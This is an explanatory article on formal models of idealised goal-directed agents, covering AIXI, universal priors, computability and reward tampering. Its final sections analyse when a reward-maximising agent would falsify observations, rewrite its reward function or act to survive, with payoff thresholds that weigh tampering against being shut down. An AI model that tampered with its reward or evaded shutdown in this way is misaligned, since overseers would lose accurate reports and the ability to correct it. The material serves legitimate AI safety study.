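# Formal models of what a goal-directed agent would pursue without limits

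## What it means to remove a limit from an agent

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions, and that researchers model as pursuing a goal. Every real agent has limited computing power, sees only part of its surroundings, and cannot take some actions. Researchers also study idealised agents without some of these limits, called unlimited agents, to find out what pursuing a goal would then lead to. Anyone who uses the term has to say which limit is missing, because an agent with endless computing time may still know little about its surroundings or be unable to move.

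Much of the recent interest comes from AI safety researchers, who want to know whether a very capable system would gather resources, seize control of its own reward or protect its goals from change, regardless of what its designers intended.

### The parts of the model

The standard model is a loop in which the agent acts and the environment returns an observation. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines the environment as everything outside the agent. A courier's environment, for example, includes the streets, the customers and the weather.

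The history is the sequence of actions and observations so far, such as taking the bridge, finding it shut, taking the ferry and finding it running. A policy is a rule that gives the next action after each possible history, such as "take the ferry if the bridge was shut yesterday, and otherwise take the bridge". *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) writes this as a function from all finite histories to actions. A policy is much larger than a plan because it also covers histories that will never happen. With two actions, two observations and three days, the courier must have a choice ready for each of 21 histories, which gives about two million possible policies.

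A utility function gives each outcome or history a number, with higher numbers for those the agent prefers. The courier's might be the number of parcels delivered minus the number that arrive late. Reward is a narrower concept. It is a number the agent receives at each step, and the agent is built to maximise the total. Everitt and colleagues treat reward as the special case in which the utility of a history is the last reward received. Utility functions can also depend on other things, including the agent's own actions. They mention, for example, an agent that gives high utility to histories it had thought improbable, and so looks for surprises.

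Agents usually give less weight to later utility. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a parcel tomorrow is worth 0.9 of a parcel today, and a parcel the day after is worth 0.81. One parcel a day forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 parcels today. In general, if the utility of each step is at most 1 before discounting, the total discounted utility is at most 1/(1 − γ).

Since outcomes are uncertain, the agent weights each one by its probability. A route that delivers four parcels on half of all days and two on the other half has an expected utility of three parcels. The probabilities are the agent's own beliefs, which may be wrong.

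Many results use a simpler setting, the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it by five items: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states, a reward function and a discount factor. Suppose the courier's van is either fuelled or empty. Driving a fuelled van delivers three parcels and leaves it empty half the time; an empty van needs a day to refuel and delivers nothing. The value of each state is the reward expected now plus γ times the value of what comes next. With γ = 0.9:

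- V(fuelled) = 3 + 0.9 × [½ V(fuelled) + ½ V(empty)]
- V(empty) = 0.9 × V(fuelled)

The solution is about 20.7 parcels for a fuelled van and 18.6 for an empty one. How the van became empty makes no difference. If the fuel gauge is broken, the courier has to guess the state from past observations. Murphy's (2024) overview, also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, calls this kind of model a partially observed Markov decision process.

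### Limits as smaller option sets

An agent's option set is everything it can bring about. The members of this set may be policies or, as in Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the probability distributions over outcomes that the agent can produce by adopting different strategies. A limit narrows an option set F' to a smaller set F within it, and removing the limit restores F'.

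Let V(π) be the expected utility of policy π by the agent's own measure. Then

max V over F' ≥ max V over F,

because the policy that was best in F is still available in F'. The agent can always carry on as before. (Where an infinite set has no best policy, the same holds of the least upper bound.)

Suppose a courier may choose between a route worth 2 parcels and a route worth 3. The depot bars two other routes, worth 7 and 1, so the courier takes the route worth 3. If the depot lifts the bar on the 7-parcel route, the courier switches to it and gains 4 parcels. If it lifts only the bar on the 1-parcel route, the courier stays on the 3-parcel route. That limit did not bind, because the courier would not have chosen the 1-parcel route anyway. An observer who sees the courier drive the 3-parcel route every day cannot tell which of the two bars affects the courier's choice.

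The inequality implies nothing about any other measure. Suppose W counts complaints from residents, and the 3-parcel route causes one a day. The 7-parcel route might run past a hospital and cause twelve, or along an empty ring road and cause none. The inequality holds in both cases because it does not involve W. A designer who cares about W but builds an agent that maximises V therefore cannot infer from the inequality whether a freer agent will serve them better or worse.

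The result also holds only for value as the agent expects it, and only if the rest of the world stays fixed. A courier who wrongly believes that a newly opened road is clear will expect to gain but may deliver less. The second condition can fail when other agents adjust at the same time. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, cite a case from the repeated Prisoners' Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Over a fixed number of rounds, defection is the only equilibrium for players with unlimited computation, but an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists when each player is a machine with a sufficiently small number of internal states. Removing the limit from both players can therefore leave both worse off by their own measures.

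Whether a limit binds is a separate question from how much it reduces what an agent achieves. Economists call the gain from relaxing a limit slightly its shadow price. If the depot allows the 7-parcel route on a small fraction p of days, the courier's expected daily total rises from 3 to 3 + 4p, so the shadow price of the bar is 4 parcels per unit of p. The bar on the 1-parcel route has a shadow price of zero.

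A shadow price measures the effect of relaxing a limit slightly, so it can mislead about the effect of removing the limit completely. Russell and Subramanian describe an agent with three decision procedures. The first yields an action worth 0.2 after 2 seconds of computing, the second 0.5 after 5 seconds, and the third 0.7 after 7 seconds. Under a fixed deadline, the best program is the single most valuable procedure that finishes in time. If the deadline is 4 seconds, one more second adds 0.3. If it is 5 seconds, one more second adds nothing, but removing the deadline would add 0.2. A small relaxation that changes nothing is therefore poor evidence that a large one would be useless or harmless.

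### Which limits the models remove

Six kinds of limit recur in the literature on idealised agents, and each fits the same scheme.

| Limit | The smaller set F | What F' adds |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Policies that the agent's machine can carry out in time | Policies that need any amount of calculation |
| Knowledge | Policies that act alike wherever the agent cannot tell two situations apart | Policies that respond to the difference |
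| Available actions | Policies that avoid certain actions | Policies that use them |
| Time horizon | Policies that stop acting after a set number of steps | Policies that go on for longer, or for ever |
| Access to the reward signal | Policies that earn reward only through the task | Policies that interfere with how the reward is produced |
| Ability to change oneself | Policies that leave the agent's program and goals alone | Policies that rewrite them |

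The last row closely follows the model of Everitt and colleagues, in which every action also selects the agent's policy for the next step from a given set. If that set has only one member, the model reduces to that of an ordinary agent that cannot modify itself.

Time horizon is harder to classify as a limit. Letting the courier work for more days enlarges the option set, but making the courier care about more days changes the utility function. The inequality doesn't apply to the second change, because it compares two option sets under the same utility function. A courier who counts only today's parcels skips the oil change, while one who counts the whole year's parcels gets it done, even though both have the same options.

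Russell and Subramanian worked out the first row in detail. For a machine M, they define Feasible(M) as the set of all ways of behaving that programs running on M can produce. A bounded-optimal agent maximises only over this set, whereas a perfectly rational agent maximises over every way of behaving. To be feasible, a way of behaving must be computable, and M must also produce each action at the right time. Their example is a personal computer playing tournament chess against grandmasters. A program that searches every line of play to the end would choose excellent moves but lose every game by running out of time. With 8 megabytes of memory, the number of possible programs is finite (2 to the power 2²⁶), so at least one of them has the best expected score.

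Unlimited computation is a different idealisation from perfect knowledge, though people often bundle the two. As Russell and Subramanian point out, a perfectly rational agent need not be omniscient, because it maximises expected utility by its own beliefs. In Kriegspiel, a variant of chess in which the players lack full information about each other's moves, no amount of calculation will reveal where an unseen bishop stands. *Unbounded analysis*, a wiki page on AI alignment theory, keeps the word "unbounded" for computation and collects under "unrealism" four other assumptions that tend to travel with it:

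- The agent knows its environment perfectly.
- The agent can simulate its whole environment, which requires the agent to be the larger of the two or the environment to be very simple.
- Time runs in turns, and the environment waits while the agent thinks.
- The agent stands apart from its environment, touching it only through observations and actions.

A result proved under all of these assumptions may depend on any one of them. People implicitly make the third when they describe a perfect chess player without considering the time limit.

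### Why study an agent that nobody can build

The usual defence of such models begins with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe published "Maelzel's Chess-Player" (reprinted with notes in Pollin 1997, *April 1836 (Texts)*), an essay about a touring chess automaton that Baron Kempelen had invented in 1769. Poe concluded, correctly, that a person was hiding inside. He also argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that a machine like Charles Babbage's could do arithmetic because each step follows necessarily from the one before. But chess has "no determinate progression", and the opponent's free choices would disrupt any fixed sequence of movements.

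Claude Shannon, then at Bell Telephone Laboratories, gave the answer in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), which described a procedure that plays perfectly. The machine considers all its possible moves, then all the replies, and continues until every line of play ends. Every line does end, because fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move make a draw. Working backwards from the endings, the machine marks each position as won, drawn or lost, and picks its move accordingly. The opponent's freedom, which Poe thought fatal, is represented as branches in a tree of possible moves, and the machine doesn't need to predict which reply will come so long as it has an answer to each.

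Shannon also showed that nobody could run the procedure. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move and its reply give roughly 10³ possibilities, and 40 such pairs give 10¹²⁰ possible games. Shannon wrote that choosing the first move would take over 10⁹⁰ years at one game per microsecond, though his figures give about 10¹⁰⁶ years. Two players with the "unlimited intellect" of game theory would draw colours and look at the pieces, and then one would resign or they would agree a draw, without making a move.

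For practical play, Shannon proposed searching a few moves ahead and estimating the value of the positions reached, with a queen counting about 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. A machine first beat the reigning world champion in a match 47 years later. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, the company's computer of that name defeated Garry Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in May 1997, examining 200 million positions a second. Exhaustive search was still hopeless, because this was only about two hundred times the speed Shannon had assumed, which takes about two zeros off a number with more than a hundred. *Unbounded analysis* credits several new ideas developed in the meantime, including alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. IBM's engineers also improved the evaluation function and the endgame databases before the match.

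Poe also argued that the automaton could not be a true machine because it sometimes lost. He reasoned that the principle that let a machine win one game would let it win every game. Shannon called this a non sequitur, and he was right about any machine that people could build. Poe was closer to the truth about a machine with unlimited computation, since one principle would then cover every game, although even perfect play cannot force a win from a drawn position. His mistake was to assume that a limited player would share a property of an unlimited one. Anyone who reads a theorem about an ideal agent as a forecast about a real system makes the same mistake.

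The chess case supports the claim that someone who cannot say how to solve a problem even with unlimited computing power does not yet understand what the work consists of, and a faster computer will not supply the answer. For this reason, MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, chooses research problems by asking which parts of AI alignment would remain unsolved even with plentiful computing power and very simple goals. *Unbounded analysis* adds that a complete specification settles arguments. After Marcus Hutter specified AIXI, a reward-maximising agent with unlimited computation, critics could point out consequences of the design and nobody could reply that the design meant something else. The same page suggests that stronger agents may sometimes be closer to the ideal than weak ones, as early chess programs had odd habits that came from their algorithms while modern ones seem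 to just play good moves. This is plausible for chess, where the rules fix the goal and everyone knows what perfect play would be, but chess is a much weaker guide to cases where neither is true.

Russell and Subramanian argue instead that perfect rationality is the wrong foundation for the field, because no program can achieve it and it has left builders to work by trial and error. They also suspect, though they admit they have no proof, that approximations of the ideal may be poor starting points for finding the best program a real machine can run. Chess does not support this suspicion, since Shannon's practical proposal was a shortened version of his ideal search and it proved fruitful. But chess is only one case, and people cite it because it succeeded. Another difficulty, which *Unbounded analysis* concedes, is that nobody can run the code of an unlimited agent, so an error in reasoning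 about one can go unnoticed for longer than an error that makes a program crash.

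## Unlimited computation and the AIXI agent

Shannon's procedure for perfect chess needs only a vast amount of computation, because the rules determine what each move leads to. Most problems don't come with such rules. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) pointed out that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but would not do the same for driving a car, because nobody has defined exactly what solving that problem means. AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is an attempt at such a definition. The agent has unlimited computation but starts out knowing nothing about its environment except the assumption that it is computable, meaning that some program could generate the environment's responses or their probabilities.

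The problem is difficult only because the agent doesn't know its environment. If it knew which deterministic program its environment was, and had a finite number of actions, percepts and cycles, it could try every way of behaving and keep the best. Hutter considers this case unimpressive.

### Programs as hypotheses

In each cycle, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which is an observation and a reward. A hypothesis about the environment is a program that reads the actions and prints the percepts. If the agent were a courier, one program might print "bridge shut" every Monday, and another might print it whenever the courier took the bridge the day before. AIXI drops any program whose output doesn't match the percepts it has received.

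Observations never narrow the candidates to a single program, because infinitely many programs agree about the past and disagree about the future. Legg and Hutter (2007) illustrate this in *Universal Intelligence* with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The rule 2k gives 10 as the next number, but the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58. People who set intelligence tests mark 10 as correct because they rely on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data.

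In 1964 Ray Solomonoff put numbers on this principle. Take a universal machine U, which is a computer that can run any program, and feed it the results of fair coin tosses. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that its output starts with the string x:

M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), summed over the programs p whose output starts with x,

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. A particular program of three bits comes up with probability ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8, and every further bit halves the figure. A string of a trillion zeros gets a fairly high probability because a short loop prints it, while most irregular strings of that length get a minute one. The length of the shortest program that prints a string is its Kolmogorov complexity, K.

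The prior works extremely well for pure prediction. According to Leike and Hutter's *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), if a forecaster who knew the data's true source would make E errors, Solomonoff's method makes at most E plus a term that grows like the square root of E.

### From prediction to action

AIXI gives the same weights to programs that respond to actions. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

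aₖ = arg max{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ{q} 2^−ℓ(q)

The braces hold whatever each maximum or sum ranges over. The symbols mean the following:

- k is the present cycle and m is the last cycle of the agent's life.
- aₖ, oₖ and rₖ are the action, observation and reward of cycle k.
- q is a program and ℓ(q) its length in bits.
- Σ{q} adds up the weights of all programs that, when U runs them on the actions a₁ to aₘ, print exactly the percepts o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ. The percepts before cycle k have already happened, so this sum leaves out every program that the history contradicts.
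- Σ{oₖrₖ} averages over the percepts that might come next, and max{aₖ} takes the best action.
- arg max returns the action that achieves the maximum, instead of the value.

The weights need not add up to 1, since dividing them all by their total would not change which action is best. Chance needs no special treatment either, because a mixture of deterministic programs behaves like a noisy environment. U receives the actions from outside, so AIXI is separate from its world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares this to the separation between a person and a video game.

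Maxima and sums alternate in AIXI's formula because the agent will know more later than it does now. Suppose two programs are equally likely and the next percept will show which is right. In the cycle after that, action A earns a reward of 1 under the first program and 0 under the second, and action B does the reverse. An agent that fixed both its actions in advance would expect 0.5 from the later cycle. AIXI expects 1 because it can choose the later action separately for each percept that might come first.

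### A worked example

Suppose that only two programs fit the history, one of 3 bits and one of 5 bits. Their weights of 1/8 and 1/32 stand in the ratio 4 to 1, so the short program has probability 0.8 and the long one 0.2. One cycle remains, with these rewards:

| Action | Short program (0.8) | Long program (0.2) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.5 | 0 | 0.40 |
| R | 0.3 | 1 | 0.44 |

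AIXI picks R, although L is better under the more likely hypothesis. An agent that first chose the most likely hypothesis and then acted on it would pick L. AIXI instead weighs all the hypotheses by their probability, so an unlikely one can determine its choice if it predicts a large enough difference in reward between the actions.

When more cycles remain, an action may also be worth taking for the information it provides. Change the example so that L earns 0.5 under both programs. In the last cycle AIXI takes L, because its expected reward is 0.5, against 0.44 for R. With two cycles left it starts with R. The reward will be either 0.3 or 1, which shows AIXI which program is right, so it can then take the better action with certainty. The expected total is 0.44 + (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1) = 1.04, against 1.00 for taking L twice. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains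 that AIXI has no separate incentive to explore. It explores only where it expects the information to increase its total reward, and it stops once it is certain enough.

### What AIXI pursues, and in what sense it is optimal

The formula maximises only the sum of rewards, rₖ + … + rₘ. Legg and Hutter adopted a reward signal because a built-in goal would tie each agent to one task, and explaining a task in words would require an agent that already understands language. With a reward signal, whoever designs the environment sets the task. A reward of 1 for each win at chess makes AIXI play chess. But AIXI plays only for the reward, so any other way of getting the same rewards would serve it equally well, including taking control of the signal.

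Legg and Hutter also used reward to define a measure of intelligence that applies to any agent:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ.

Here V(π, μ) is the average total reward that policy π receives in environment μ, and K(μ) is the environment's complexity. The total reward in any environment is at most 1. IBM's Deep Blue scores very low because it does well at chess but achieves close to nothing in other environments. A crude learner that keeps a table of which rewards followed which actions scores higher because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

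A high score does not guarantee success in any particular environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes, asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn, and hands over the note if the player says yes. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player will have learned to say yes every time. But the questioner shoots anyone who says yes to the thirteenth, and a less intelligent player who has missed the pattern may say no and survive.

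AIXI achieves the highest possible Υ. As Genewein and colleagues put it, no other agent earns more reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, though others may earn more in particular environments. This follows from the definition of Υ, which is expected reward under the same weights that AIXI uses to maximise expected reward. Legg and Hutter say they derived the measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to match AIXI's equations. The result therefore gives no independent support for the weights, and somebody who rejects them has no reason to accept the measure. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes roughly this position. It supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

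### The choice of reference machine

The weights depend on the universal machine U, because a program's length varies from one programming language to another, and any bizarre program is very short in some language. This does little harm for prediction. A translator of fixed length lets one universal machine run another's programs, so switching machines changes every complexity by at most a constant, and the number of extra errors is also bounded. As late as 2012, Hutter described AIXI as essentially uniquely defined.

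Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that no such guarantee exists for an agent that acts. Their main construction, the dogmatic prior, can be built for any computable policy π, such as always doing nothing. It gives a weight of ½ to an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture of hypotheses as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. It gives the usual mixture itself a weight of ε/2. While the agent follows π, both predict the same percepts, so no evidence can shift the odds between them. With ε = 0.1, the odds stay at 10 to 1, and the expected value of departing from π is at most 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, on a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI therefore follows π for as long as it expects π to yield more than 0.1.

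AIXI with a dogmatic prior can do worse than random guessing. Suppose the task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction, and π is a policy that gets every third bit right. AIXI with the dogmatic prior for π keeps getting a third of the bits right, while tossing a coin would get half right on average. A pure predictor with a bad prior would recover, because it receives the same data whatever it predicts. AIXI's data depend on its actions, and the prior makes it expect bad outcomes if it departs from π, so it never takes the actions that would correct the prior.

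A second construction, the indifference prior, applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime of m cycles. Every program for the new machine must begin with m extra bits, which scramble the agent's m actions before the rest of the program reads them. Every action leads to the same percepts with the same probabilities when averaged over all the scramblings. Every policy is therefore optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

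Leike and Hutter call both machines unnatural, but it is hard to exclude both with a rule. The indifference prior is easy to object to because its shortest program has more than m bits. The dogmatic prior is harder to object to because, with ε = 0.1, its machine needs only about 4 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. Translating in the other direction takes roughly as many bits as describing the ordinary machine, π and ε, which is not many if π is simple. A rule requiring short translators would also need a reference machine to measure from, which returns us to the original question of which machine to choose. An earlier attempt to find a natural machine looked for a stable distribution over machines that simulate one another, but no such distribution exists.

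These results damage most of the senses in which people had called AIXI optimal:

| Notion | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality in the true environment | No policy earns more there | The agent would have to know the environment in advance |
| Pareto optimality | No policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one | Every policy qualifies |
| Highest Legg-Hutter score | Most reward on average under the weights | Depends on the reference machine |
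| Strong asymptotic optimality | The shortfall from the best achievable value shrinks to zero in every environment | Impossible over all computable environments |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | The shortfall, averaged over time, shrinks to zero | An agent with added exploration achieves it; AIXI does not |

Pareto optimality can't single out a good policy because every policy is Pareto optimal. Wherever a rival policy first acts differently, some computable environment gives full reward for the original policy's action and none for the rival's. The Legg-Hutter score is not much more useful, because it depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. An AIXI built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when another machine defines the score, and any computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum under some machine.

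AIXI is still guaranteed to learn to predict correctly the value of the policy it actually follows, whichever universal machine is used. It also succeeds at predicting sequences if it cares only about the next reward, because no threat of later punishment can then deter it. Adding exploration also helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts as if it were true. But an agent can meet the weak asymptotic standard by falling into a trap, where the best available policy is simple and earns almost nothing.

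Genewein and colleagues note that researchers often treat the choice of machine as irrelevant in the limit. They say it may matter in practice, and suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources. This would correct some bad priors. A record of one harmless departure from π rules out the environment that punishes the first departure, but not one that punishes only a departure nobody has tried yet. Anyone who says what AIXI would do in some situation therefore has to name the machine or show that the answer holds for all machines.

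### Why no computer can run AIXI

A large enough computer could search the finite tree of possible chess games, but no computer of any size could run AIXI, because the innermost sum requires the agent to know which programs print the right percepts. A program that has printed nothing after a million steps may print the right thing later or may run forever, and no general method can determine which. A computer can approximate the sum by running all programs in parallel and adding each one's weight when its output arrives. The total rises towards the true value, but nobody can tell how close it is.

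A quantity is limit computable if some procedure gives provisional answers that eventually come as close as one likes to the right one, even if there is no way to tell when they have. Hutter's 2012 overview placed AIXI in this class, but in their paper on computability, Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI is not limit computable by default. One reason is that two actions can have exactly the same value. The agent could take either, but finding out that they are tied may take for ever. The other reason is that the original definition of value over an infinite future conditions on the agent surviving for ever, which makes value even harder to compute.

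Both problems can be fixed if the agent settles for an action within some small ε of the best and calculates value recursively, one step at a time. These changes make the agent limit computable. Leike and Hutter consider this the minimum requirement for an ideal agent, because no ordinary machine could approach anything harder, and such a model would be useless as a guide to practical research.

### What approximations keep

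Hutter's bounded version, AIXItl, performs at least as well as any other agent whose program has at most l bits and computes for at most time t per cycle. Its own computing time is on the order of t × 2^l. Even for l = 100, which is too few bits for most interesting programs, this is about 10³⁰ times t. AIXItl can also fail because it relies on a system of formal proofs. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, describes a "Gödel prior" under which AIXItl takes no action.

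*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) takes a more practical approach, replacing the two parts of the formula that require the most computation. It plans by sampling possible futures instead of enumerating them, and predicts using context tree weighting, which averages over models in which the next symbol depends on a limited stretch of recent history. Hutter reports that the agent learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) describes the approximation as largely preserving AIXI's generality. This is fair in the sense that one program can learn many games, but the class of environments it can learn is far smaller than the class of all computable ones.

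Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large model to predict text from the whole internet may be another such approximation, since good prediction amounts to good compression. If so, adding a planning procedure to the model would approximate AIXI. They call the arguments for this incomplete and inconclusive, and they accept that AIXI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

All these designs work with a model of the environment. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, dispense with one. Their agent, AIQI, never simulates the environment or plans ahead, and it predicts only how much reward will follow an action:

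1. It defines the return as the discounted reward over the next H steps, rounded down to one of M levels. With a discount factor of 0.9, a horizon of 29 steps leaves out at most 5 per cent of the maximum.
2. Its hypotheses are rules that predict the return from the history and the next action. It weights and updates them much as AIXI does its environment programs.
3. A return stays unknown until H steps have passed. AIQI therefore enters returns in its record only at intervals of N steps, with N at least H, so that the ones it needs are always complete.
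4. It takes the action with the highest predicted return, except that with a small probability it picks an action at random.

Kim and Lee prove that for any ε above zero, with suitable settings, AIQI's value eventually comes within ε of the best achievable from its current situation and stays there. AIXI cannot match this over all computable environments, because no deterministic policy can do so for ε below ¼. The proof for AIQI requires what game theorists call a grain of truth, meaning that AIQI's hypotheses must include the true pattern of returns that its own behaviour will produce. This requirement is circular because that behaviour depends on the hypotheses. Kim and Lee resolve this circularity with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the device.

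So a universal agent can do without planning, but it still needs ideal prediction. The full form of AIQI is no easier to run than AIXI, though Kim and Lee also tested a computable approximation. The random actions prevent a bad prior from permanently ruling out experiments, but they never stop, and some may do irreversible damage. Such damage doesn't count as a shortfall under the theorem, which compares AIQI with the best policy from its current position, however bad that position is.

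### Goals other than reward

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, December 2025) extends AIXI to utility functions that need not be sums of rewards. One motive was safety, since a designer might then specify the agent's goal directly. These utility functions still depend only on the history of actions and percepts, so they can refer to the world only as the agent observes it.

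The function must be continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make little difference to its value. Without this condition there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent that does not discount gets a single reward of 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t. Pressing at step 10 earns 0.9, and pressing at step 100 earns 0.99. It is always better to wait one more step, but an agent that always waits earns nothing.

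Hypotheses that stop predicting create a less obvious difficulty. A program may print percepts for a while and then stop, and no algorithm can filter out all such programs in advance. A hypothesis might give probability 0.5 to the next percept being 0 and 0.3 to its being 1, leaving 0.2 unassigned. To calculate expected utility, the agent needs a rule for handling the unassigned probability.

On the death reading, the missing probability is the chance that the interaction ends there, and the utility function has to assign a value to the shortened history. On the ignorance reading, the hypothesis makes no prediction about what follows. The agent then considers every way of spreading the missing probability over possible continuations and uses the lowest resulting expected utility, a calculation known as a Choquet integral. The two readings agree for ordinary AIXI if rewards are never negative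 and can be zero, because the worst continuation is then zero reward forever, which has the same value as death.

They give different results in what Wyeth and Hutter call the perilous environment. In each cycle the agent takes either a safe action with a reward of 1 or a risky one with a reward of 2, and the risky action ends the interaction with probability ½. The reward in cycle t is weighted by 2^−t. Always taking the safe action is worth ½ + ¼ + … = 1. An agent that always takes the risk receives the reward of cycle t with probability 2^−t, so on the death reading its policy is worth 2 × (¼ + 1/16 + …) = 2/3, which is less than the safe policy is worth.

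The ignorance reading reverses the ranking. Wyeth and Hutter note only that the risky policy's value is above 2/3, but the definition gives 4/3. The lowest reward in this environment is 1, so even the worst continuation gives 1 per cycle, which contributes 1 to the value. The risky policy also receives an extra 1 in every cycle before the predictions stop, which adds 1/3.

Another odd consequence of the death reading is that subtracting a constant from every reward can change which policy the agent prefers. In ordinary decision theory it can't, because every policy loses the same amount. Suppose 3 is subtracted from every reward, so that the safe action gives −2 and the risky one −1. On the death reading, the safe policy is now worth −2 and the risky one −1/3, so the agent switches to the risky policy, because an interaction that has ended adds no further negative rewards. Wyeth and Hutter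 cite earlier work on suicidal behaviour in agents with negative rewards. On the ignorance reading, both values fall by 3, to −2 and −5/3, and the ranking doesn't change.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death. The ignorance reading also has a computational advantage. Under suitable conditions, a program can approximate the resulting values from below, while on the death reading this can fail if rewards may be negative. But Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone is no reason to expect the worst. Another option, dating back to Solomonoff, is to rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. In the perilous environment, this removes the danger and makes the risky policy worth 2.

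## When the agent can reach its own reward signal

An agent that maximises reward, as AIXI does, will interfere with its reward signal if that yields more reward than doing the task. Researchers call this reward tampering, or wireheading. The second name refers to experiments in the 1950s in which Olds and Milner put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains. The rats pressed the button that switched on the current so persistently that they forgot to eat and sleep.

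*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two forms of tampering. An agent can change the reward function, which is usually a computer program that turns information about the world into a number, or it can falsify the information that goes in. A courier paid per delivery could rewrite the pay formula, or could make the scanner report deliveries that never happened. If the formula instead counts doorbells rung, a courier who rings them and runs away is exploiting a bad measure but not tampering, because the formula is unchanged and the count is accurate.

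### The delusion box

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, according to the wiki page *Delusion Box*. Ring and Orseau later modelled false information in their 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, using an imaginary device called the delusion box. In each cycle the agent chooses an ordinary action and writes a program for the box, which applies the program to the next observation before the agent sees it. The initial program leaves observations unchanged. Ring and Orseau compared four agents that predict and plan as AIXI does but maximise different things.

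The reward-seeking agent sets the box to report the maximum reward of 1 forever once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let p be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward from honest work. Relying on the box is worth at least p per step. Honest work is worth at most pr + (1 − p), which assumes that it would earn the full 1 if there were no box. The agent therefore uses the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. If honest work earns 0.8, this threshold is about 0.83.

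The goal-seeking agent treats its goal as reached when its observations match a certain pattern, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose reaching the goal honestly takes five steps, but two forged observations would match the pattern. A working box then brings success three steps sooner, making it eight times as valuable, so the agent uses the box whenever p exceeds 1/8.

The prediction-seeking agent gains utility for each observation it predicts correctly. It programs the box to print something monotonous, such as endless zeros, so it stops making prediction errors.

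The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. Ring and Orseau argue that this agent may try the box but will not use it consistently, because the box only returns what the agent's own program dictates and hides the richer world behind it. They suggest that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. But Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, points out that its utility function is very specialised. The agent would be of little use to someone who wants parcels delivered, for example, because it only wants to learn.

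Ring and Orseau then let the environment alter the agent's program. In a simple case, the program either stays as it was or becomes a "simpleton" that always sets the reward to 0. The reward is then 1 for exactly as long as the original program survives, so the best reward-seeking agent behaves like an agent whose only aim is to survive. It can still see danger because it can falsify the reward and leave the rest of each observation alone. The prediction-seeking agent has to replace its observations, which blinds it to danger, and if it looks at the world again it will make prediction errors. Ring and Orseau present these results as statements with arguments because they do not prove all of them.

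### When tampering pays

The delusion box costs nothing to use, but most real interference would take time. Suppose honest work earns 0.8 per step, while tampering takes one step that earns nothing and then yields 1 per step. Over ten steps, honest work earns 10 × 0.8 = 8 and tampering earns 9 × 1 = 9. Over m steps, tampering wins if

m − 1 > 0.8m, which means m > 5.

Over exactly five steps, honest work and tampering both earn 4. If there is no fixed end and the agent discounts future reward by a factor γ per step, honest work is worth 0.8/(1 − γ) and tampering is worth γ/(1 − γ), so tampering is worth more when γ is above 0.8.

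The attempt might also fail. If it succeeds with probability p, the result depends heavily on what happens after a failure:

| After a failed attempt | Tampering wins if | Over 10 steps | Over 101 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent goes back to honest work | p > 4/(m − 1) | p > 0.44 | p > 0.04 |
| Someone shuts the agent down | p > 0.8m/(m − 1) | p > 0.89 | p > 0.81 |

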